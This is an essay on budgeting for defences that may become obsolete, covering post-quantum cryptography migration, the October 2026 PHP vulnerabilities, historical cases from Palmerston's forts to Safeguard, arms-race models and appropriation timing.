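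In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for quantum computers to factor large numbers. The method can be illustrated with 15. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a period of 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the prime factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the prime factor 5. For the 617-digit numbers commonly used in encryption, the hard step is finding the period, which a large quantum computer could do quickly.

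A version of Shor's method also breaks encryption that uses elliptic curves. Symmetric encryption, where both sides already share a key, is much safer. Attacking AES-128, a common symmetric standard, would take about 18 billion billion steps that must run one after another, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

A future machine also threatens data that people send today. An attacker can copy encrypted records now and read them once the machine exists, so new encryption in 2035 won't protect a record copied in 2027. The White House budget office (OMB) describes some obstacles in its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024): storage is expensive, attackers have to guess which files are valuable, and many systems change keys so often that breaking one key reveals little. OMB still expects these obstacles only to slow an advanced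 adversary.

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to change the encryption, and z the years until a machine can break it. Some data will become readable too soon if:

x + y > z

Suppose patient data must stay secret for 10 years, changing the encryption takes 8 years, and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 12. The last records sent under the old encryption go out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 18, but the machine can read them from year 12, which leaves a gap of 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 years. Any record sent under the old encryption after year 2 will become readable before its ten years are up. The ministry would have to finish the change in two years to avoid this.

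Eight years may be too short for the switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards institute, NIST, notes that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at the same pace the switch would end between 2034 and 2044.

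### When the machine might arrive

The arrival date, z, is the hardest of Mosca's numbers to estimate, and researchers can bring it closer without building anything. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits and 8 hours. In May 2025 one of them cut the number of qubits by a factor of 20, as *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) recounts. A later design called Pinnacle would need fewer than 100,000. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated that it would take 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that suppresses one of the main kinds of error.

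These figures assume different hardware, so they exaggerate how much closer the machine has come. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others and would take nearly a month. The paper's own design could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key within minutes using fewer than half a million superconducting qubits, a route it describes as better understood and probably more feasible. The largest machines in 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), so builders may still need about 400 times as many.

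Officials may get little public warning of the next improvement. Researchers withheld the circuits behind the half-million estimate and instead published a mathematical proof of the circuits' properties. Another group openly published a comparable method three months later.

The first machine would expose some organisations sooner than others because, at 3.14 days per key, it could break only about 116 RSA keys a year. A foreign ministry's most important keys might become unsafe at once, while a small clinic's might stay safe for years.

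### The American budget and deadlines

In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget estimated that moving government systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year, in 2024 dollars. This is a rough order-of-magnitude estimate that covers only priority civilian systems and leaves out defence and intelligence. Much of the money would go to replacing old equipment whose encryption cannot be changed, so part of the cost comes from having bought systems without replaceable encryption.

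The agencies behind the estimate don't yet know their own costs. An audit for Congress, GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), found that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the preparations it checked. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the audit, 21 of the agencies had made cost estimates that they admitted were not fully accurate, and the other three had made none. Eighteen lacked expertise in cryptography, and 23 had done none of the recommended testing. The auditors first reported to the government in September 2025, so most of their evidence is at least a year old, but agencies can't train that many specialists in a year.

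The deadlines have since moved earlier. In June 2026 the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important civilian systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. Putting signatures second makes sense under Mosca's inequality. An attacker can't use a future machine to impersonate somebody today, so x is close to zero for most signatures. NIST's plan of October 2026 discourages the old public-key methods after 2030 and forbids them in federal systems after 2035.

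If agencies had to do all the work in the $7.1 billion estimate between 2027 and 2031, the cost would average about $1.4 billion a year. The order provides no money, and agencies need only carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

Even agencies that meet the deadlines may be late. A record that is sent under the old encryption at the end of 2030 and must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no quantum computer can break that encryption before 2041. GAO reports that some experts expect such a computer within 10 to 20 years, which could be as early as 2036. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late". For data with long-term value, the ministry should therefore start migrating now rather than wait until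 equipment is due for replacement.

The new encryption could also become obsolete. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method that NIST was still considering as a standard, in about an hour. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) therefore told agencies to build systems that let them swap one method for another. One way is to name the method in a settings file, so that staff can change it without waiting for new software. An attacker may exploit this flexibility by tricking two computers into choosing an old method that both still accept, so staff must also be able to switch old methods off.

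Agencies may also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. This would have protected users against the attack on SIKE, but Vought calls it "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Pilots are due in 2027 and 2028, before most priority systems change over. Agencies should make other changes when they replace equipment anyway.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

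Volunteers maintain PHP, a programming language that runs about three quarters of the websites whose language analysts can identify. In August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately told PHP's developers about two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The developers kept the flaws secret while they worked on a fix. Details leaked on 20 October, and the fix came out the next day, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Government services went offline, including the Dutch digital identity service and the Paris police prefecture's website.

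This fits the definition of sudden obsolescence badly. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, so the sites had been vulnerable all along, and a free update fixed them. RSA is different, because no update can make factoring hard for a quantum computer. A ministry that treated PHP as obsolete would waste money rebuilding its websites in another language.

*European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Dutch and Finnish agencies took sites offline before the fix was available, so slow patching doesn't explain the first shutdowns either. A ministry that installed every update within an hour would still have had to choose between closing its sites and leaving them vulnerable. If a day offline costs $1 million and a breach would cost $50 million, closing is worthwhile when the chance of a breach that day is above 2%.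 Filters helped somewhat. The internet company Cloudflare updated its filters against the first attacks, but called them only a stopgap.

From 21 October, the speed of patching did matter. Don Smith of the security firm Sophos said in Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* that the immediate difficulty was finding every place where PHP runs, because it is often hidden inside other products. Automatic updates to WordPress, the most common website software, did not install the fix. PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer get regular updates, according to Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026), so their users needed a special fix or a newer version. Replacing old versions on a schedule would have helped those users.

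The difficulty of finding such flaws was itself a defence, though no ministry had bought it, and it may be the one that has really become obsolete. People had missed these flaws for more than ten years before researchers found them with advanced AI tools. Another security firm, Wiz, said AI models let its staff build working attacks on several applications within hours. The number of flaws found in 2026 is on course to be about twice the previous year's record. If a hospital takes ten days to install each fix and the number of serious flaws doubles, it will be vulnerable for up to twice as many days. It would have to install fixes in five days to be as safe as before.

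Ministries could prepare for both quantum computers and another failure like PHP's by listing which software and encryption each hospital uses, and where. Only one of the 24 American agencies had a complete list of the vulnerable encryption on its priority systems. Such a list is general capacity because it is useful whichever method an attacker defeats next. Staff have to keep it up to date, so ministries should budget for it every year.

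## What past arms races did to defence budgets

AI defences are too new for anyone to know how a long programme will turn out, but Britain and the United States have had decades to judge the defences they bought against steamships, bombers and missiles. In each case, it helps to ask what officials knew when they spent the money, how much they spent and when, what changed, what still worked afterwards and what else they could have bought.

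### Britain's coastal forts

In March 1858 the French navy ordered its first seagoing ironclads, steamships with iron plates over their wooden hulls. Steam let warships operate close to shore whatever the wind, and armour let them stay there and fight. The old guns around Britain's naval dockyards could not damage the ironclads. A Royal Commission of 1859 recommended new forts, and on 23 July 1860 the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, asked the House of Commons to pay for them.

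The commission wanted £11 million, according to Palmerston's figures in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The government was then spending around £70 million a year in total. Palmerston thought £9 million would be enough if ordinary revenue paid for the guns, and he asked for £2 million in the first year, the most he thought the builders could use. He wanted to borrow the money and finish in three or four years, because paying from yearly revenue might take 18 or 20. Sidney Herbert, the war secretary, gave another reason for the loan in Hansard, which was that money granted in the usual way would have lapsed on 31 March, just before the summer building season. The radical MP John Bright predicted that the forts would cost twice as much as planned.

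According to Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, officials had detailed drawings of the French ships because the French wanted to impress Britain and hid nothing. But officials did not know whether guns would overcome armour. Palmerston suspected that better guns might make armour useless, and in late 1862 the gunmaker Joseph Whitworth fired a 70-pound shot through a copy of the side of HMS Warrior, Britain's first seagoing ironclad. Such guns threatened the French ships, but also any fort that might one day face them.

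Work on the forts went slowly. Lambert says that little was complete when Palmerston died in 1865, and according to Hansard, the government had spent £5,332,806 of an estimated £7,470,000 by the end of 1868. Some of the delay was useful, though only by accident, because it left the government free to change the design. Hansard also records an MP's complaint that, years after the first vote, engineers still had not decided whether to build in granite alone or to add iron shields. Had they finished by 1864, as Palmerston promised, they would probably have had to rebuild much of the work.

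Bright's prediction was wrong, at least for the building work. By July 1869 the government was asking for a final £1.51 million, which brought the total to £7.46 million. The total stayed below £9 million partly because the government abandoned forts it had not begun, and it excluded the cost of arming and staffing the rest. One opponent calculated that the full list of forts would need 1,104 guns and more than 32,000 men. The Royal Armouries, a museum that now occupies one of the forts, says the government never fully met the demand for guns.

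According to Hansard's report of the 1869 debate, Peter Taylor wanted to stop work on the forts and said the government was throwing good money after bad. Edward Cardwell, by then the war secretary, replied that the country had already paid for four-fifths of the work, but that was a sunk cost and no reason to pay for the rest. If a fort needs another £1.5 million and will be worth only £1 million when finished, the government should leave it unfinished however much it has already spent.

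Cardwell had a better argument about two forts at Spithead, the anchorage off Portsmouth. Another MP, an army engineer, wanted to save £225,000 by giving them one tier of guns instead of two. Cardwell said that at one fort each gun position would cost £8,663 with two tiers and £12,500 with one. These averages include foundations that the government had largely paid for. Each position in the second tier would add only about £4,800 (two at £8,663, less one at £12,500), and that is the amount to weigh against its benefit. The Commons voted to keep both tiers by a majority of nine.

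The money for the forts could have bought ships instead. Hansard records an MP claiming in 1862 that twenty ships of the kind he proposed would cost less than half as much as the forts. By the end of the decade Britain had 47 ironclads built or under construction, at a total cost of about £10 million according to The Times. At that average of £213,000 each, the £7.46 million for the forts would have paid for 35 more. Herbert's objection to relying on ships was that a fleet tied to its own dockyard is no use anywhere else. But ships, unlike forts, could move when the threat changed.

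The Admiralty was more patient with its ironclads than the army was with its forts. The Duke of Somerset, who ran it, ordered only a few until sailors had tried the Warrior at sea. He also kept half-built wooden battleships that his yards could quickly convert to ironclads. When France began ten more ironclads, he had five of these hulls converted, and the first was ready in 1863, two years before the first of the French ships it was meant to match. This hedge worked because British industry could build faster than French, but it was still a gamble, as his own admirals had warned him in 1861 that France might command the Channel by the following spring.

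Historians disagree about whether the forts deterred France. Lambert thinks the vote to fund them did, even though little had been built, because it showed Napoleon III that Britain would pay to keep its independence. He points out that from mid-1860 the French ordered floating batteries to defend their own coast, which they would need only if they expected Britain to control the sea. But the Commons did not begin to vote on the loan until that summer, and Britain had ordered the Warrior more than a year before, so the ships could explain the French orders without the forts. C. I. Hamilton, whose 1993 history Lambert cites, concluded that the French were interested in attacking the dockyards but would not have dared to invade. If so, the forts on the landward side, which guarded against an army already ashore, were the least useful part of the scheme. Soon after Prussia defeated France in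 1870–71, local people were calling the forts "Palmerston's Follies".

### From the Naval Defence Act to the dreadnoughts

In 1889 Parliament approved £21.5 million for 70 warships over about five years. The Naval Defence Act adopted the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to be as strong as the next two navies combined, then those of France and Russia. Ministers hoped the size of the programme would persuade both countries to stop competing, but both kept building, and within five years Britain had approved another large programme. William Gladstone, who as Chancellor had fought Palmerston over the forts, resigned as Prime Minister in 1894, largely because he would not accept the new programme.

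The ships lasted reasonably well. The eight large battleships built under the Act joined the fleet between 1892 and 1894 and were out of date within about fifteen years, but one was still useful enough in 1914 to bombard German positions on the Belgian coast.

The bigger loss of value came in December 1906, when HMS Dreadnought joined the fleet. It had ten 12-inch guns, whereas earlier British battleships had four, and its new turbine engines made it faster than any of them. Britain then had roughly twice as many older battleships as Germany. If the figures were 50 and 25, and one new ship was worth three old ones, then after each country built ten new ships, Britain would have the equivalent of 80 old ships and Germany 55. Britain's lead would shrink from two to one to less than one and a half to one. Critics accused Admiral Jackie Fisher, who had pushed the design through, of throwing away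 the navy's advantage.

Fisher's supporters replied that the older ships would have lost their value anyway, because the United States and Japan were already designing battleships with many heavy guns. If Britain could not prevent the change, it could at least be first, and its yards finished the Dreadnought in little more than a year. Germany did not begin its first comparable ship until 1907 and had to widen the Kiel Canal to let the new ships through. In the example, Britain regains most of its old lead if it builds 15 new ships to Germany's ten. The argument is good if the change is coming anyway and the country that moves first can also build fastest.

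In the spring of 1909 British ministers thought that Germany might be secretly speeding up its shipbuilding and could have 17 dreadnoughts by early 1912. The Admiralty wanted to order six more, while Winston Churchill and David Lloyd George argued that four were enough. The cabinet ordered four and promised another four if they proved necessary. That condition was vague, and a noisy public campaign demanded all eight at once. In July the government approved the second four, citing new battleships in Austria-Hungary and Italy, although nobody had shown that Germany was building in secret.

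In 1912 Germany had about half the 17 ships that ministers had feared. Churchill later wrote that he and Lloyd George had been right about the figures but wrong about where Europe was heading, since Britain was glad of the extra ships in 1914. The ships proved useful even though Britain had bought them because of a false alarm, so the outcome is a poor test of the officials' judgment.

The more serious criticism, made in *The Great Race*, Breemer's study of naval innovation, is that both countries entered the First World War with the wrong fleets for the war they had to fight. The main fleets fought only once, at Jutland in 1916, and German submarines came much closer to defeating Britain than German battleships did. With hindsight, Britain should have spent some of the money on small escorts for merchant ships. But escorts could not have replaced its battleships, which kept the German fleet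 in port and so made the blockade of Germany possible.

### The Ten Year Rule and radar

In August 1919 the British government told its armed forces to budget as if the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928, when Churchill was Chancellor, ministers made the ten years restart every day, so the assumption would stay in force until somebody cancelled it. The cabinet did so in March 1932, after Japan invaded Manchuria, and serious rearmament began about three years later. The rule had assumed ten years' warning, but war with Germany came seven and a half years after the cancellation.

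The naval historian Stephen Roskill blamed the rule for much of Britain's weakness in the 1930s. John Ferris, writing in 1987, argued that it had little effect on the services' budgets in its first years. The spending totals partly support him. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, but it had already dropped to £189 million by 1921–22 as the wartime forces went home, a steep fall that would have happened under any rule.

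Weapons bought in the 1920s would also have been poor value by 1940. The Hurricane, one of the Royal Air Force's two main fighters in the Battle of Britain, first flew in November 1935, when the force was still flying biplanes. Losing factories and skilled workers did more lasting harm. By 1938 British firms could not make armour plate fast enough for the navy, so the Admiralty ordered some from Czechoslovakia. The government would have done better to pay a few firms to stay ready, even if they produced little.

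Britain nearly expanded an air defence system that was becoming obsolete. In the 1920s and early 1930s the Air Ministry built concrete mirrors on the coast to focus the sound of approaching aircraft. The largest was 200 feet long and could detect a bomber roughly 20 miles away, but that distance gave less and less warning as bombers got faster. The ministry was planning a chain of mirrors around the Thames when radar appeared.

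On 26 February 1935, from a van in a field near Daventry, Robert Watson-Watt and a colleague detected a bomber up to eight miles away by picking up a BBC transmitter's radio waves reflected off the aircraft. The government released a little over £10,000 for further experiments. In December it approved £60,000 for the first five stations, and in 1937 a chain of about 20. The network, known as Chain Home, was operating day and night by Easter 1939. Each payment was larger than the last and followed results from the previous one, so the ministry could have stopped at any stage having lost little.

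The radar stations were useful only because the RAF could act on their readings. Operators telephoned the readings to a central room, where staff combined them with other reports and passed the result to the airfields. Controllers there directed the pilots by radio. Much of this organisation dated from the defence of London in the First World War, and the RAF had kept it going through years of small budgets with volunteer observers and exercises. In 1936, before the radar chain existed, the RAF began working out at Biggin Hill how to guide fighters to a bomber. Germany also had good radar in 1940 but nothing like this system. Because the British government had already spent modest sums on people and procedures, the RAF could use radar as soon as it arrived.

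Chain Home faced out to sea and was not precise enough to guide a fighter close to a bomber in the dark. German night raids killed about 40,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, while the RAF was still developing radar for night fighters.

Fighters faced strong competition for money from bombers and the army. Until late 1937 the air force preferred to buy bombers. The case for fighters came from a civilian minister, Thomas Inskip, who argued that they were cheaper and would do more to prevent a quick German victory. The army was short of money for longer. Ministers cut its share of the 1934 rearmament plan by about half, and it went to France in 1939 with too few good tanks.

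### SAGE and Safeguard

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and was building bombers that could reach America. The US Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a better air defence, and in 1953 it chose a design in which computers would collect radar readings from across the continent and guide fighters towards the bombers. It called this the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. The first centre opened in 1958 and the network was complete by the early 1960s. Estimates of the cost depend on whether they include the radars and aircraft, but many are around $8 billion or higher.

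By then the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, and SAGE could do nothing against missiles. American officials were hardly surprised, as they had been hurrying to build their own since 1954. They had some reason to continue with SAGE, because as late as 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles ready to fire and well over a hundred long-range bombers. But the SAGE centres stood above ground, so even a few missiles could have destroyed many of them before the bombers arrived. From 1959 the Pentagon cut back its plans for air defence, including the underground centres that would have been harder to destroy. The last SAGE computers ran until the early 1980s.

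Some people defend SAGE for what it did for computing. Paul Edwards's 1996 book *The Closed World* argues that SAGE probably could not have done its military job, but that it shaped the American computer industry. IBM learned to manufacture large, reliable machines, thousands of people learned to program, and an airline reservation system drew on the experience.

These benefits were real, but they do not show that SAGE was worth its cost. One of the most valuable inventions, a fast memory made of small magnetic rings, was already working in 1953 in the prototype, an MIT computer called Whirlwind that cost less than $10 million. The training and manufacturing experience came from building the full system, but the government could have bought both separately for much less than $8 billion.

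President Nixon announced Safeguard, a missile-defence system, in March 1969, mainly to protect America's own missile silos. A 1972 treaty allowed each superpower two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they agreed to a limit of one site each. The American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it, and the army stopped operating it in February 1976, after spending roughly $6 billion on the programme.

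The Soviet Union had been putting several warheads on each missile. Ten missiles with ten warheads each would have used up all 100 interceptors, even if every interceptor hit its target. The treaty stopped the United States from adding more, so officials had known since 1972 that the site could not grow to meet the threat, but Congress kept funding it for three more years. One of the site's radars is still used to watch for missiles and track satellites. Supporters also say that Safeguard gave the Soviet Union a reason to sign the treaty. That may be true, but it would justify the spending up to 1972 much better than the spending afterwards.

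### Whether defence spending provokes the rival

Gladstone thought large armaments helped to cause wars. Palmerston's answer was that British defences might make the French angry, but only because they made Britain safe from French anger. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, turned this kind of disagreement into mathematics in the 1930s. If x and y are what two countries spend on arms each year, his equations are:

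dx/dt = a × y − m × x + g

dy/dt = b × x − n × y + j

The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending changes. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival, m and n measure how much the burden of its own spending restrains it, and g and j measure what it would spend because of its own grievances or ambitions.

Suppose a and b are 0.5, m and n are 1, and g and j are $10 billion. Each country's spending settles at $20 billion a year, which is half its rival's $20 billion plus $10 billion. The first country then adds a $6 billion defence programme, which raises g to $16 billion and its spending to $26 billion. The rival responds by raising its spending to $23 billion, the first country then raises its own to $27.5 billion, and they eventually settle at $28 billion and $24 billion. The programme has cost the first country $8 billion a year instead of $6 billion,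 and its rival spends $4 billion a year more on weapons. If the rival did not react (b = 0), the programme would cost only $6 billion.

The race settles down only when the product of the two countries' restraint (m × n) is larger than the product of their reactions to each other's spending (a × b). If a and b were each 1.2 instead of 0.5, spending would keep rising until one country gave up, ran out of money or went to war. Richardson found that European arms budgets just before 1914 fitted his equations closely, but he had only a few years of data, and all the countries had other reasons to spend more. An official also cannot look up how strongly her own country's rival reacts.

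Countries have reacted to their rivals' new weapons and defences to very different degrees. Lambert reports that France ordered two larger ironclads in June 1859 in response to the Warrior, and ten more a year later. It then slowed down because the ships were expensive and were not changing British policy. In Richardson's terms, the burden outweighed the reaction. After the Dreadnought, Germany passed laws in 1906 and 1908 to build bigger ships and build them faster. There is little sign that Germany reacted to Chain Home, perhaps because the British kept it secret.

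Missile defence is the clearest example of a defence provoking more attack weapons. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow, and the United States developed missiles with several warheads partly to overwhelm them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty then kept the Moscow defences small, but the United States deployed the warheads anyway, and the Soviet Union followed. By the time the American Safeguard defence system opened, multiple-warhead missiles had made it almost useless.

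The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which may leave everyone less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Forts can help a country attack, even though they cannot move. Lambert explains that Britain planned to win a war by destroying the French base at Cherbourg, and that forts at Portsmouth freed the fleet to do it. France therefore had a reason to dislike them. Some computer defences could also help an attacker. A hospital's offline backups threaten nobody, but a team that finds unknown flaws in software could hand them to an intelligence service, and a rival government cannot see whether it does.

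### Nitze's test

In the 1980s the United States considered a much larger missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set out conditions for it in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). The defence had to be feasible, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The last condition meant that overwhelming the defence had to cost the Soviet Union more than maintaining it cost the United States (newspaper clipping, Reagan Library, 2025).

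A defence meets Nitze's criterion if stopping an extra warhead costs the defender less than adding it costs the attacker, so that the ratio of the two costs is below 1. Suppose the warhead costs $10 million and the defender has to fire two interceptors at $8 million each to stop it. The ratio is 1.6, so the defence fails. If interceptors fall to $4 million each, the ratio is 0.8 and the defence passes. The attacker then has no reason to build more warheads just to beat the defence, because they would cost more than the interceptors needed to stop them.

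The test counts only the cost of the next unit and ignores money already spent, so it suits the Spithead forts. A gun position on the upper tier cost about £4,800, and an average British ironclad cost as much as 44 of them. Cardwell said that ten guns would bear on each approaching ship. Even allowing for the price of the guns and crews, and for the cheaper French ships, the upper tier may well have passed. But a defence that passes the test can still fail if the attacker goes round it. In the 1869 debate an MP asked why an enemy would land opposite a large fort when he could go 30 or 40 miles along the coast.

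Costlow, a supporter of missile defence, objects in *A Curious Criterion* (2022) that Nitze wrote his conditions for systems that did not yet exist, and that the government seldom applies them to other weapons. He would compare the cost of a defence with its purpose and with the value of what it protects. If one warhead would do $10 billion of damage and a poor attacker can afford only five, spending $80 million to stop all of them is obviously worthwhile, even if the defence costs 1.6 times as much as the attack. Nitze's test matters most when the attacker can afford to keep adding weapons. A much richer defender can also afford a bad ratio for a while, spending $1.6 billion for every $1 billion its rival spends.

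Both sides also disputed the costs. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, from 1985, quotes a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost 1% or 2% as much as SDI, which would make SDI 50 to 100 times as expensive. The paper calls this claim extreme and argues that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more than SDI's critics alleged and probably work less well, so the cost ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI. It adds that costs change with technology and doctrine. But attackers' costs can fall too, so a favourable estimate made before the system existed was a better reason to continue research than to start building.

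The Soviet Union had its own reasons to predict that it could respond to SDI cheaply. A week after Nitze's speech, US Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam noted that Soviet officials were doing all they could to argue that SDI would force them to build more missiles. They may have believed this, but they would have made the same argument if they feared that SDI would work.

### The trouble with famous cases

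The programmes in these histories that took longest to build suffered most from changes along the way.

| Defence | Main decision | In service | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal forts | 1860 | Late 1860s | Heavier guns, sea mines |
| HMS Dreadnought | 1905 | 1906 | Very little |
| Chain Home | 1935 | 1939 | Faster bombers, which it could still detect |
| SAGE | 1953 | 1958 to early 1960s | Intercontinental missiles |
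| Safeguard | 1969 | 1975 | Many warheads on one missile, a treaty limit |

The earlier formula for obsolescence predicts this, since a design protects nobody if it becomes obsolete while it is being built. But five programmes prove very little, especially when they were chosen because people still talk about them.

Writers like to cover spectacular wastes of money, such as a fort that never fired on an enemy, which can make defence programmes seem to fail more often than they do. Suppose a country has 100 defence programmes, and a breakthrough ruins 20 of them. If historians write about half of the ruined ones and a tenth of the rest, readers will find ten failures and eight successes, and will conclude that more than half of such programmes fail, when the true share is a fifth.

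Deterrence adds to the problem, because people may later call a defence a folly if it scared off the attacker. Chain Home, Britain's wartime radar network, is famous as a success because Germany attacked and tested it. If Hitler had stopped expanding after 1938, taxpayers might have remembered it as a waste of money.

These examples are also biased in the other direction. Britain and the United States were rich, and neither lost a major war because of these purchases. Including countries that bought the wrong defence and were then conquered would make mistakes look more damaging. The examples also leave out projects that ministries rejected, some of which might have been better than anything they built.

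An official who wants a fairer estimate could list every defence programme above a certain size that one country approved over, say, thirty years, including those it later cancelled. She could count how many still worked five and ten years after entering service. This would give her a better starting figure than SAGE does for the yearly chance that a new defence stops working.

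## Getting the money approved in time

In 1860 Britain's war secretary wanted a loan for the coastal forts partly because ordinary grants lapsed just before the building season. Budget calendars still cause this kind of trouble. Lead time starts only when somebody has agreed to pay, so a ministry that waits for evidence must then also wait for approval. Its defence will be ready in time only if:

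approval time + lead time ≤ warning time

Suppose the official's ministry has already paid for a prototype filter and a trained team, so it can protect the hospitals six months after it gets the money. It expects twelve months' warning. Ministries in her country submit budget requests by the end of March, the legislature votes in December, and the money arrives on 1 January. If clear evidence appears in late March, she gets the money in nine months. If it appears in early April, she waits nearly 21 months. The average wait is 15 months, so the filters arrive nine months late on average and three months late in the best case.

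Slow approval also weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier example of a possible attack on the hospitals, waiting was cheaper than buying an early defence if the chance of a timely warning was above about 0.36. If that chance is 0.6 but half the warnings come too late for the legislature to act, the chance of a usable warning is 0.3, so the ministry should buy early.

Legislatures have several ways to avoid the yearly deadline. They can approve money that stays available for several years (a multi-year fund), or approve it now for use in later years (an advance appropriation). They can let an agency promise to buy something that does not exist yet (a purchase guarantee), or set aside money to be released only when a specified condition is met. After an attack, they can vote extra money outside the usual calendar (an emergency supplemental, in American usage).

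| Instrument | Who must agree | Time from evidence to money | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Ministers, then the legislature | 9 to 21 months in the example | The request misses the deadline, or the vote is late | Agencies still spend at last year's level |
| Multi-year fund | The legislature, once | Weeks | Its legal purpose or authority doesn't cover the new threat | Unspent money beside unmet requests |
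| Advance appropriation | The legislature now, and later ones by leaving it alone | Weeks, once the start date has passed | A later legislature takes the money back | Transfers to other programmes |
| Purchase guarantee | An agency and a supplier | Weeks or months to sign, often years to deliver | The supplier can't make the product | Missed milestones |
| Reserve with a trigger | Legislature or donors beforehand, then whoever certifies the trigger | Days to months | The trigger is too strict | Harm grows while the money stays locked |
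| Emergency supplemental | The whole legislature, after the event | Days to more than half a year | Too few members are alarmed, or they disagree about conditions | Agencies borrow from other programmes |

### Annual budgets and stopgaps

American agencies begin preparing a budget about 18 months before the year it covers. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, they started in the spring of 2025. When the year began, Congress had completed none of its 12 regular spending bills, and agencies were funded by a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding. The Senate passed the resolution by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The resolution expires on 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the regular bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's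 *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*.

Congress has used stopgap funding in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). On average, the stopgaps lasted 118 days before Congress finished the year's spending bills. American officials should therefore add about four months to the planned approval time.

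Stopgaps are hardest on new defences. Under the current law, agencies may not use the money for programmes that had no funding in fiscal 2026, and must spend in the most limited way possible, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. The Pentagon may not start programmes, sign multi-year contracts or raise production rates. Congress includes such limits to keep its options open for the full year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). But the limits also stop agencies from starting work on this year's threats while they continue to pay for protection against last year's. Before fiscal 2018 the Pentagon listed about 75 weapons programmes that a stopgap would delay, according to the Congressional Research Service.

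Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a stopgap. In late November the White House asked for a new stopgap to 31 March with a long list of anomalies, including $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). An agency with a small programme has to get onto that list or, when the rules allow it, use money left over from earlier years. Stopgaps can also extend laws for short periods. The current one extends legal protection for companies that share information about cyber incidents, but only until 11 December.

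On 2 December negotiators were working towards a funding extension into late March but still disagreed about limits on the war in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran military action*. If they agree to extend funding to 31 March, agencies will be funded at roughly 2026 levels for half the fiscal year. A new programme that an agency began planning in spring 2025 could then not start before April 2027 unless it won an exception. If the negotiators fail to agree, most affected work will stop. Agencies went 42 days without funding in autumn 2025. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security, which helps defend civilian government networks, went without funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

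Annual budgets still have an advantage when defences become obsolete quickly, because each year legislators can stop funding those that no longer work. Stopgap budgets lose much of this advantage, because legislators usually use them to continue old programmes without reviewing whether they are still useful.

### Money for several years

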